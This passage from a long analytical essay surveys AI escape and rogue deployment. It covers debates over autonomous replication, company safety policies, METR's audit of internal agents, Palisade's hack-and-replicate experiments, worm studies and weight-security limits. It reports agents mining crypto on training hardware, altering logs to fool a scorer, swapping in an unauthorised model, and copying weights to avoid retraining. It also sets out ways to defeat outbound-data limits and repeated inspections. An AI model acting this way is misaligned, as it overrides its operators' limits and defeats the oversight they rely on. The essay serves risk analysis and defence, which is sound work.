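Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that he thought the opposite. He expected escaped AIs to live on the fringes of society and put much of their effort into hiding. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improved their models, with far fewer chips. If they grew rich enough to spend large sums, they would attract police attention. Meanwhile, companies would be giving sensitive work, including AI research, to millions of other models that might be just as badly aligned. Ngo compared worrying about escaped AIs to worrying about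 North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China raced to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. He made an exception for superintelligent AIs, which he thought could overcome all these difficulties.

Ngo also said that ARA had started out as a benchmark that was easy to measure and roughly tracked other dangers, and that people had mistaken it for a danger in itself. He argued that it was a low bar because most humans could do things like buy compute, whereas the more plausible threats required expert or superhuman hacking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought ARA would take the skill of a decent but not amazing software engineer, and Ngo accepted that this was probably right.

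ARA is a low bar, so it is a poor measure of how close a model is to real power, but models will also clear it early. Greenblatt therefore concluded that if a model can't survive on its own, its developer can mostly rule out the more direct dangers too. Once a model can survive, the developer needs a better argument for ruling them out.

Greenblatt agreed that the threat was not very compelling by itself. He was more worried about a world that was trying to slow AI development. AI projects run by humans need employees, which makes them easier to find and stop, but escaped AIs would supply their own skilled labour and could carry on while everyone else had paused. He suggested that powerful escaped AIs might make a serious slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. Ngo answered that a world able to pause AI development could easily constrain escaped AIs too. Greenblatt thought this was maybe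 60 per cent likely, which was not high enough for him to feel comfortable.

### Who would sell them the chips

Ngo thought it would be hard to stop escaped AIs from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on compute. Greenblatt doubted the second part, because it would mean policing everyone who bought or rented a server with eight good chips. Another participant said they had rented three such servers the week before without any identity check.

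METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk agreed with Greenblatt on this point. He wrote that a great many chips around the world were untracked and that AIs with money could get some through human intermediaries. He added that other countries might keep looser rules even if the United States and its allies bought up or confiscated powerful chips.

Wijk and Greenblatt also worked out whether a very large model could run on ordinary rented servers, which are connected more slowly than those in a purpose-built cluster. Wijk assumed a model that takes up ten terabytes of memory, spread over twenty servers of eight chips each. For every fragment of text, each server would have to pass about 32 kilobytes of intermediate results to the next. A one-gigabyte-per-second connection could handle at most about 30,000 fragments a second, and Wijk halved that to be realistic. At that rate the servers would use only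 20 to 25 per cent of their computing power. He called this borderline but probably workable, though he said a different type of model or a patchier connection could make it much harder.

But Wijk made only a limited claim, that roughly human-level AIs might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried. He did not expect them to get as much as 5 per cent of the world's chips, and he thought their position would worsen as governments and manufacturers took more care over who received the newest chips. He also did not think that surviving would be enough to do significant damage, which would probably take much greater abilities or resources. These are good reasons to rank the threat below others, as METR did that November.

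So Wijk and Ngo largely agreed about how much power escaped AIs would have, but disagreed about whether they could be exterminated. Ngo's argument that escaped AIs would fall behind is convincing as long as the leading companies keep developing AI as fast as they can. It doesn't show that anyone could get rid of the escaped AIs, and a small population that nobody can remove might become important later if the companies slowed down or if it could upgrade to better open-weight models. One participant thought that escaped AIs might have more compute than the companies, because they could steal it. That seems unlikely for large models, since most computers on the internet lack suitable chips and the owners of large clusters would probably notice the unauthorized use.

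Another objection, from economics, is that long before an AI can run a business alone, companies will run similar businesses with AIs they control. Competition among those companies will push the price of an AI's work down until it is barely above the cost of the chips, which would leave an escaped copy with almost no profit to support itself. This argument is strong for honest work but much weaker for fraud, where lawful companies do not compete.

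Segerie conceded in the discussion that some of his language had been too strong, and that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design. He now expected most of the adaptation to come from people, as open-source programmers found ways to make models smaller and run them across scattered machines. But he still wanted governments to draw a red line at ARA, which he saw as one of the last places to do so before AI reached human level.

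### How AI companies rank the danger

Anthropic's safety policy has moved a long way towards Ngo's view. Under the first version, in September 2023, early signs of autonomous replication would trigger a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. The trigger mattered because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. A model would count as showing early signs if it succeeded at half of a listed set of tasks overall. One reader objected that this made safety a matter of definition, since a model would officially lack the ability whenever Anthropic's tests failed to bring it out.

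In October 2024, Anthropic turned the replication trigger into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would undergo more tests, and Anthropic would speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but those safeguards would no longer be required immediately. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the ability, at the levels it first considered, did not require ASL-3. Those levels were fairly modest. Anthropic said its autonomy tests at the time covered tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

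Anthropic then removed replication from the thresholds altogether when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version has thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for AI that automates research. The change log gives no separate reason for the removal, but the new thresholds suggest where Anthropic sees the danger. The policy's main near-term example of misaligned AI is a model used widely inside an AI company, where it could interfere with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic had already written in 2025 that its worries about automated research concerned sabotage by AI systems inside the company and generally did not depend on stolen weights.

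Anthropic still wants strong protection for weights, mostly against human thieves, and it plans to check its internal logs for suspicious behaviour by AI systems as well as by staff. Most of the effort goes into preventing the weights from leaving the company, and little into measuring how a model would manage if they did, which is close to what Leike recommended.

OpenAI made a similar change to its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The company had tracked autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards, but moved it to a research category for dangers that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking.

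*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) gives the critics' answer that the barriers are real but will weaken. A frontier model that wanted to leave would have to take or recreate its weights, and would need a lot of specialised hardware. But small open-weight models are improving quickly, and a capable system might train a smaller model to imitate it, switch to a different model or find more efficient ways to run. (It is debatable whether switching models would count as the original AI escaping, since the replacement might not share its goals.) The paper also considers people who deliberately release self-replicating agents. They would face fewer barriers, and their agents would not need to want to escape.

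The growth in AI capabilities also supports the critics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put the skill needed for autonomous replication at tasks that take a person weeks, while GPT-5 could complete software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes half the time. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the length of task that agents can manage has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, it would reach a 40-hour working week around the end of 2026 and two working weeks in the spring of 2027. A 50 per cent success rate on software tasks is still far from surviving for months while people try to shut the AI down, though an AI that fails to rent one server can try another.

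Anthropic's reason for dropping the trigger in 2024 concerned the capability levels it first considered. Models can now complete tasks much longer than two to eight hours, so that reason is no longer enough to justify the decision. Ngo offers a better defence of the current ranking, arguing that a badly aligned model can do more damage from inside an AI company than from a rented server. This argument applies to models whose weights companies keep private. An open-weight model has no position inside a company to abuse unless someone gives it one, and no company's policy on guarding weights can contain it.

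## The case that an AI could escape control without leaving

The best hardware for a misaligned AI may be the hardware it already runs on. An escaped copy would have to find chips, pay for them and hide, and it would fall behind as companies trained better models. A model that stays put gets its chips, electricity and repairs from its owner. Ajeya Cotra made this point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that an AI company has a huge pool of compute that an agent could use if it obtained an ordinary employee's credentials. Patel added that most of the world's compute will belong to OpenAI and Anthropic from 2028, so an AI that compromised both would have most of the world's capacity to run AI.

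The owner could still stop such a model, so to escape control it would have to run unnoticed or become so useful that its owner would not switch it off.

### Running unnoticed

Redwood Research worries about rogue deployments because they would be much easier to start than a catastrophe would be to cause. An AI of roughly human ability would need many steps to amass a fortune or build weapons, and a developer that monitored those steps would have many chances to catch it. Starting a rogue deployment takes very few steps. An agent that does AI research on a machine holding its own weights already has everything it needs to run another copy, and could do so without the developer's monitoring. The many suspicious steps needed to cause a catastrophe would then go unmonitored.

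The amount of compute would make a big difference. At the low end of Redwood Research's range, an agent misuses 100 chip-hours (about half a day on an eight-chip server) that its developer had authorised for another job. At the high end, an AI controls most of a data centre without anyone noticing.

People could start a rogue deployment too. An employee might run the model without safeguards for private gain, and hackers who couldn't get the weights out of the building might run the model there and use it remotely. Redwood Research thinks defences against such people might mostly be enough to stop a human-level AI from doing the same.

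Two papers from April 2025 described similar dangers. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warned that agents might sabotage safety work and build up harmful capabilities on the developer's own servers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* considered a company that automates its research with a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues goals its developer would reject. The company would keep giving the AI more access without knowing what the access was for. Both papers discussed hypothetical cases, but by the end of the year an agent had actually diverted its owner's hardware.

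### Crypto-mining at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of the AI agent ROME, describes an incident during the agent's training on Alibaba's cloud. The cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The developers suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred over several training runs with no clear pattern. When they compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the flagged traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

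The agent had used chips meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that the currency's network rewards with coins. It had also opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks didn't require them. The developers call these actions side effects of reinforcement learning, training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They say the mining took compute away from training and raised costs, but they don't say how many chips it used, how long it lasted or where any coins went.

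This case shows that an agent can divert its owner's hardware without being told to. It is weaker evidence of planning, since nothing in the paper suggests that the agent had a use for the money. It was also not a rogue deployment, because the diverted chips were mining coins rather than running more agents. Mining is relatively easy to notice because a miner has to communicate with the currency's network. An agent that used spare chips to run extra copies of a model might produce no unusual outbound traffic, so its owner would have to spot the extra jobs or the missing capacity.

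### METR's assessment of four companies

An agent could take its owner's chips to finish a task rather than out of ambition. Users usually give agents a limited compute budget, and developers train them to complete tasks very persistently. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by a careers organisation, calls this the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026. In one example, a user told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem with the help of an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scorer would check only the output, then found a free model online and used it instead.

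METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026, examined whether agents inside AI companies could go further. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk led the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast it was improving. In a related project, METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model.

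METR judged that agents at all four companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent could get about as much compute as the employee it worked for had, use it to set up machines that run other agents, and hide this from casual oversight. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

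When progress was easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the two apart.

METR found that AI agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions, but it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

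METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. Some of the 44 came close to what a minimal rogue deployment would have required. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The list can't include incidents that went unnoticed, and METR says it also can't rule out much worse incidents that companies chose not to report.

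The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own private information. Any of them could also have withdrawn silently partway through, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to its assessment. These limits would tend to make the companies look safer than they were. They therefore cast little doubt on the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, but they are a reason to be more careful with the finding that large ones were not.

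### Cotra's argument, step by step

After the METR report, Cotra helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026, she argued that a rogue deployment could eventually take over the AI company it was in. Some steps of her argument describe things that have happened, while others are conjecture.

The scenario begins with agents gaining enough access inside a company to start other agents. This step has been partly observed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access inside the company's systems on 19 July 2026. Cotra told Patel that the agents then drew a lot of attention to themselves and that OpenAI quickly shut them down. She thinks they may have had the permissions to start a rogue deployment, but she describes no evidence that they started one.

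The deployment then has to stay hidden, and the claim that it could is conjecture. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents using a small fraction of the company's compute and interfering with the tools that might reveal them. The July agents did try to alter records of their own actions, but they were trying to deceive an automated scorer and barely considered human observers. Cotra thinks this was because they had read a research paper that led them to expect an automated check. She believes they would have tried just as hard to deceive people if the paper had mentioned human reviewers. That is plausible, but outsiders can't test it because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

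People keep supplying compute and better models, and Cotra says companies train new models every few weeks. A rogue deployment inside a company might benefit from this, though that is conjecture. Cotra suggests that its agents could contact each new model and tell it how to join them, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal. The group would then get upgrades at the company's expense, which an escaped copy would not.

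The company also hands over more of its work to AI. METR has observed at least the early stages of this too, finding agents doing significant engineering work at the companies it studied. Cotra argues that the handover would both give a rogue deployment more power and hide it. Agents already make so many careless mistakes that if one sabotaged a piece of work, people would probably assume it was another mistake.

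In the last step, which is entirely conjecture, the rogue agents control the company and the development of its future models while governments and armies depend on those models.

Cotra forecast in August 2026 that agents would probably be able to set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment within six months unless companies dramatically improved their security. She said this might already be possible, but that she couldn't fully judge because it depended on each company's security. She did not predict that agents would take over a company within the six months.

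The claim that the deployment would stay hidden has the least support. Companies would buy chips, train models and delegate work whether or not a rogue deployment existed, so the evidence for those steps does little to show that one could survive. In the spring, METR found that agents were especially bad at stealth. Cotra's best answer is that the July agents hardly tried to hide from people, so their failure to hide is weak evidence of how well they could. For the forecast to come true, agents would need both a reason to hide from people and much more skill at it than METR found.

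### When the owner is unwilling to stop

An AI would not have to hide if its owner were unwilling to lose it. Oliver Sourbut discussed this in an earlier essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, after officials at the UK Foreign Office asked him that question. He listed six properties that make a system hard to unplug and argued that enough of any one of them could be sufficient. Developers have good commercial reasons to build some of them.

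| Property | Why it makes a system hard to unplug | Do developers have a reason to add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system does harm before anyone can react | Yes, because they compete for customers |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power, or don't see that its effects are harmful | Mixed; it may come about by accident |
| Robustness | Backups and spare parts keep it running when one part stops | Yes; reliable services need this |
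| Dependence | Stopping it would damage other things people value | Yes, because they compete for customers |
| Defence | It can resist or deter an attempt to stop it, for example with weapons, propaganda or legal protection | Mixed; it may come about by accident or malice |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows faster than people can remove it | Mixed; it may come about by accident or malice |

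An owner's dependence on an AI system can protect the system even if the owner fully controls the hardware and has strong suspicions about what the system is doing. Suppose a hospital performs 100 operations a day, and AI agents schedule them, book the staff and order the supplies. The hospital no longer employs the people who used to do this work. Its managers then receive a warning that the agents may be falsifying records.

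Without the agents, the hospital could perform only 30 operations a day for the 15 working days it would take to hire replacements, so switching the agents off would mean cancelling 1,050 operations. Suppose that, if the warning is right, leaving them on would do as much harm as cancelling 10,000 operations. Managers who compared these harms would switch the agents off only if they thought the warning had more than a 10.5 per cent chance of being right (1,050 divided by 10,000).

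Suppose the hospital had kept enough trained staff to perform 80 operations a day without the agents. Switching the agents off would mean cancelling only 300 operations, and the threshold would fall to 3 per cent. If the warning had a 5 per cent chance of being right, this hospital would stop the agents and the one without spare staff would leave them running, although the agents would have done nothing to cause the difference.

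Real managers might hesitate longer than the arithmetic suggests. They would see the cancelled operations at once, whereas the harm from carrying on would be uncertain and might come later. They would also have to persuade others. Sourbut asks who the "we" is that intends to unplug a system, since anyone who would lose from the shutdown has a reason to resist. A developer could stop the model for all its customers at once, but that would impose losses like the hospital's on thousands of organisations and end the developer's income from them. If agents did most of the developer's research, that research would stop too, while its competitors carried on.

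Sourbut expected people's feelings to matter perhaps as much as money in the near term. He thought that some would resist unplugging an AI because they depended on it emotionally or were concerned for its welfare, a concern he considered misplaced. He recommended that people avoid relying on unproven systems, or plan how to limit the damage of stopping them. In the invented hospital, that would mean paying staff every year for work that the agents normally do, an expense that managers tend to cut.

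### Every later inspection

The main reply to the fear of a hidden deployment is that an AI running on its owner's computers would have to pass every inspection the owner made. 80,000 Hours lists some of the records that would have to be consistent with one another, including transcripts, command histories, cloud logs and bills. Rein thought that Anthropic might well miss any particular rogue action by a badly misaligned Claude. But the model would need to take many actions to achieve anything significant, and he estimated that Anthropic would catch it within a few days, or weeks at most. Anthropic could then find and reverse most of what the model had done.

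Repeated inspections can be very effective even if each one is poor. If a weekly inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding a rogue deployment, the deployment has about a 0.4 per cent chance (0.9^52) of surviving 52 of them. If each inspection has only a 1 per cent chance, the deployment has a 59 per cent chance of lasting the year. The owner can also keep old logs and search them again when it has better tools. An escaped copy on a rented server would face much less scrutiny of this kind.

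But these figures hold only if the inspections fail independently, and Cotra gives a good reason to doubt that. Her team relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation. She told Patel that the team had no real protection if the model had deliberately done poor work or lied. A rogue deployment that could influence the model used for inspections might get through all of them in the same way. Cotra accepts that slower AI progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment, but she isn't confident that they would find it even with twice as long.

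*Dynamical models of AI governability*, a post by the AI research group EleutherAI, treats this as a race between AI's ability to evade monitors and its ability to build them. More advanced AI will be better at both, so the outcome depends on which improves faster. If oversight falls too far behind, people may lose the tools they need to catch up.

Some checks depend less on an AI's honesty. An owner can compare the chips it pays for with the jobs it knows about, although agents with enough access might falsify the list of jobs. An owner that suspected a rogue deployment but couldn't find it could shut down the whole data centre, which Redwood Research describes as a last resort. A company that relied on its agents for most of its work would be reluctant to do that on suspicion alone.

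## Whether a model can copy itself to other machines

To leave its owner's hardware, an AI has to copy itself to another machine, and researchers have tested this step more than any other part of an escape. A working copy needs the weights, a machine with room for them, software to run inference, and an agent harness that lets the model take actions. The main experiments all made some of this easier than it would be in reality. The researchers gave the model access to the second machine or chose one with poor defences, and in several cases the model copied another model's weights instead of its own.

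### From separate tasks to whole copies

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) was the first serious attempt to measure whether a model can copy itself to other machines. Its four simple agents attempted 12 tasks and completed only the easiest, but the paper warned that this result couldn't rule out success by the next generation of models. To test copying, the agents had to set up GPT-J, a small public model, on a rented server. Google DeepMind and OpenAI later ran similar tests with another small public model, Mistral-7B. These tests measure whether an agent can install a model, which would be useful in an escape, but the agent isn't copying itself.

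In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 open-weight models on the whole task of self-replication, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They ran each model ten times, telling it to replicate itself as a new running instance. A run succeeded if the copied model and its harness were both running in the new location and answered a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the two best each succeeded in seven of their ten runs. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), few enough to run on a good home computer.

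The models had to work out the steps themselves, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list. But the instructions included login details for the target. The target was also only a container, a walled-off part of the same physical server, so nothing left that machine. The experiment shows that fairly modest models could do the technical work of copying themselves once they had access to a destination.

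Pan and colleagues left out closed models, whose weights their developers keep private, because a copied harness would still depend on the developer's servers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broke replication into tasks in *RepliBench*, such as passing an identity check at a financial service or buying compute from a cloud company. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to set up a copy and keep access to the machine it ran on. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

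*RepliBench* did not require a model to do all the tasks in a single run, so the 60 per cent figure is not the chance of a complete replication. If replication had four stages and a model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. Lower chances at the later stages would reduce that figure.

An earlier *RepliBench* result should be read with similar care. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but it got credit for a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 7 per cent chance of success per attempt would pass about half the time. The rule is fair for renting a server, where a failed attempt does little harm, but too generous for any step where one failure might alert somebody.

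### Palisade's study of May 2026

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that investigates dangerous AI abilities, tested whether an AI agent could both break into a machine and copy a model onto it. In the main experiment in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the agent worked in one container and attacked a small website in another. The researchers built the website with a single easy flaw, left out the defences that a real company would add, and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them.

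The researchers told the agent which target to break into and instructed it to install a full copy of a model and its harness there. No human helped after that. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests, even if it did nothing else. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, using 22 versions of the instructions. The table gives the results for the first target.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
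|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
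| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The study's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused. This is reasonable for measuring ability, because refusals depended heavily on the circumstances. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62 per cent of the time against the first target and never against the second. But the rates overstate how often someone who simply asked would get a working copy. Counting refusals cuts GPT-5.4's rate by more than half.

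Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent is easy to misread, because the model never copied its own weights. It ran on servers outside the experiment and sent commands over the internet, and each successful run ended with the target machine running Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Palisade included closed models mainly to estimate how well open-weight models would do once they became as capable. The result is strong evidence that Opus 4.6 could install a model on a machine it had broken into, but no evidence that it could get hold of its own weights.

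Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it moved the weights across in only eight, and only two of those copies responded. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of the 36 runs it didn't refuse and moved the weights in all 35, and 29 of those copies responded. So nearly all of the improvement came after the break-in, in transferring a very large file and getting software to work on an unfamiliar computer. Developers can train a model to refuse to hack, but they will find it hard to hold back these later skills because paying customers want a model that is good at setting up servers.

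In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert, said the trajectory was what was "genuinely new". Other experts in the article thought it was too soon to panic. Both reactions are reasonable. The rise from two successes in 36 runs to 29 in 36 is much too large to be luck, but the targets were less secure than anything a competent company would put on the internet.

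Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. It rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on one of them with a single set of instructions. The agent broke into the next machine, installed its own weights and harness there, passed on the instructions and started the copy, which then did the same to the next machine. Each machine had a different flaw. The agents made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped the experiment.

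That was one successful chain, so it doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In a version that used containers, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first copy, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. Multiplying these gives about a one in 1,000 chance of making three copies in a row with one attempt at each. A real agent could keep trying, though. If each attempt took an hour and had a one in three chance of success, as Qwen3.6-27B roughly managed against the first target, an agent would need three hours on average to make a copy. Its success rate would then matter less than how long it could continue before someone stopped it.

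The study did not test whether agents could find suitable targets. The agents were given their target's location, and every target had suitable chips and enough disk space, which for Qwen3.5-122B meant about 119 gigabytes. Few servers on the public internet have such chips, and Palisade thought that finding servers that do and that an agent could also break into was probably the main obstacle to spreading in the real world.

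### Mixed networks and television boxes

The following month, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on a network where most of the machines were not built for AI. The researchers built a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, all of which they had given common security flaws. They ran the test 15 times, leaving the worm alone for seven days each time.

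On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and spread to 20, or 62 per cent of the network. Its longest chain of copies was seven generations. Three of the flaws it exploited became public only after the model's training ended, so the worm had to obtain information about them during the experiment.

Only those of the 20 machines with suitable chips ran the model, however, and many did not hold a copy of it. The rest ran the worm's other software and sent queries to a machine that had the model, much as an agent on a laptop calls a model in a data centre. The worm could survive the loss of any one machine, but a defender who found and disconnected all the machines with suitable chips would leave the others without a model to direct the worm.

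The worm also depended heavily on its human designers. Guan and colleagues think small models had done badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked technical knowledge, so they wrote a harness that split the job into phases and supplied the relevant facts for each. The worm spread well with this help, which suggests they were right. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people could build than of what a small model could do alone. The researchers withheld the details of the harness and gave the worm no means of hiding.

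Two Anthropic researchers have since asked whether a model could spread without any data-centre chips. In October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) described several experiments with cheap household devices. In one, the researchers bought 15 off-brand television boxes at about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. According to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), the model produced 0.39 fragments of text per second, so an answer of a thousand fragments would take about 43 minutes. People set up the boxes, so this experiment tested only whether the hardware could run a model.

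In another experiment, an agent using a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware it tried. The agent again installed a different model from its own, this one with 8 billion parameters, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The article also says that notes left by earlier generations of agents raised the installation success rate from 45 per cent to as much as 84 per cent. If so, agents that can pass on what they learn may get better at installing models without any improvement in the underlying model.

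The researchers then tested the steps together by having GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, spread the 8-billion-parameter model across eight simulated Android devices on a sealed network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The devices did not require a password, so the researchers treated the results as an upper bound.

GLM-5.2 was not copying itself either, because it is far too large for a television box. The model it installed is much less capable, so a population of those small models would probably stop spreading. Zhou and Freeman write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and they extrapolate to one from this experiment. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. If these models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on this task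 by the end of 2026. The researchers expect such a replicator might be slow, with a population that takes days to double, but hard to shut down because it would have no central point.

After reading the Anthropic study, Saxton wanted to know what a small model could do on hardware he already owned. He put a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could use. The model followed his rules fairly well, but then tried to switch on a nonexistent garage light that was not on the list. A single test of one tiny model proves little, but a model that fits on such a device is still far from being able to break into another.

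### Whether a model would try without being told

In the experiments so far, people told the agents to copy or spread a model, so the results measure what a model can do but not whether it would try without being told. AISI tested more than 30 systems over two years and had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication by the end of 2025.

Researchers have set up situations in which models try to copy themselves. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Palisade's paper reports that the model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control group. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half the models they tested tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of computers and put under pressure to keep a service running.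 Pan and colleagues reported runs in which a model doing unrelated work came across a plan to shut it down and successfully copied itself before the shutdown.

These results show that a model can turn to copying itself as a means to some other end. They are weaker evidence of how often a model would do so in ordinary work, because the researchers supplied both a motive and an easy opportunity. That frequency matters less for an open-weight model, since anyone who wants it to spread can tell it to. For a closed model, it matters a great deal, as does whether the model can access its own weights.

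### Why a closed model is a harder case

A closed model's weights are usually on a different machine from its harness. If a customer's agent took complete control of the computer it was working on, it would find a harness, some notes and a password for sending requests to the developer, but not the weights. To get the weights, it would have to break into the developer's servers, as any outside thief would.

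An agent that does AI research inside the company may already have access to the weights, but it would still have to send them to machines outside the company. Developers do not usually publish the size of their closed models, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 93 days.

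| File | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One terabyte | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 119 gigabytes (Qwen3.5-122B) | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours | 11 days |
| 13 gigabytes (26 billion parameters at half a byte each) | 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 29 hours |

A developer can therefore make theft much slower by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. The limit does not have to interfere much with the machines' normal work, because their normal output is text. A thousand-token answer is roughly 4 kilobytes, so one terabyte holds about 250 million answers. Because the machines normally send so little data, a sudden, steady stream is also easier to notice.

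*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger security Anthropic adopted that May. The company said it had set preliminary limits on outgoing data and that its systems could block suspicious traffic. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make stealing the weights before anyone noticed very difficult, even for an attacker already deep in its systems.

A resourceful thief could shorten the time needed to copy a model out. A company may have to send out hundreds of millions of answers, so it can limit each machine's outgoing traffic much more tightly than its total traffic. But a thief who controlled 100 machines could take a different piece of the file from each, and at 1 megabit per second per machine, one terabyte would be out in 22 hours. Storing each parameter in a quarter of the space would cut the time on one machine from 93 days to 23, though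 it usually makes a model somewhat worse. Limits on network traffic also don't stop an employee from walking out with a disk, or protect a copy that the company has legitimately sent to a cloud partner with weaker security.

That is why limits on outgoing data are only one part of the usual advice. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways in which an attacker might steal weights. It recommends that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems and reduce the number of people with access. The report is mainly concerned with human thieves, up to and including the best-funded intelligence agencies. Much of its advice should also work against a model, except for measures that rely on keeping outsiders out, because an agent that does engineering work for the company already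 has access to its systems.

Nobody has published a trial in which a closed frontier model had to take its own weights from a realistic copy of its developer's defences. The nearest evidence is Palisade's experiment, in which Opus 4.6 was good at every step after a break-in. A similar model could therefore probably get its weights running if it got them out and found enough suitable chips.

### What open weights change

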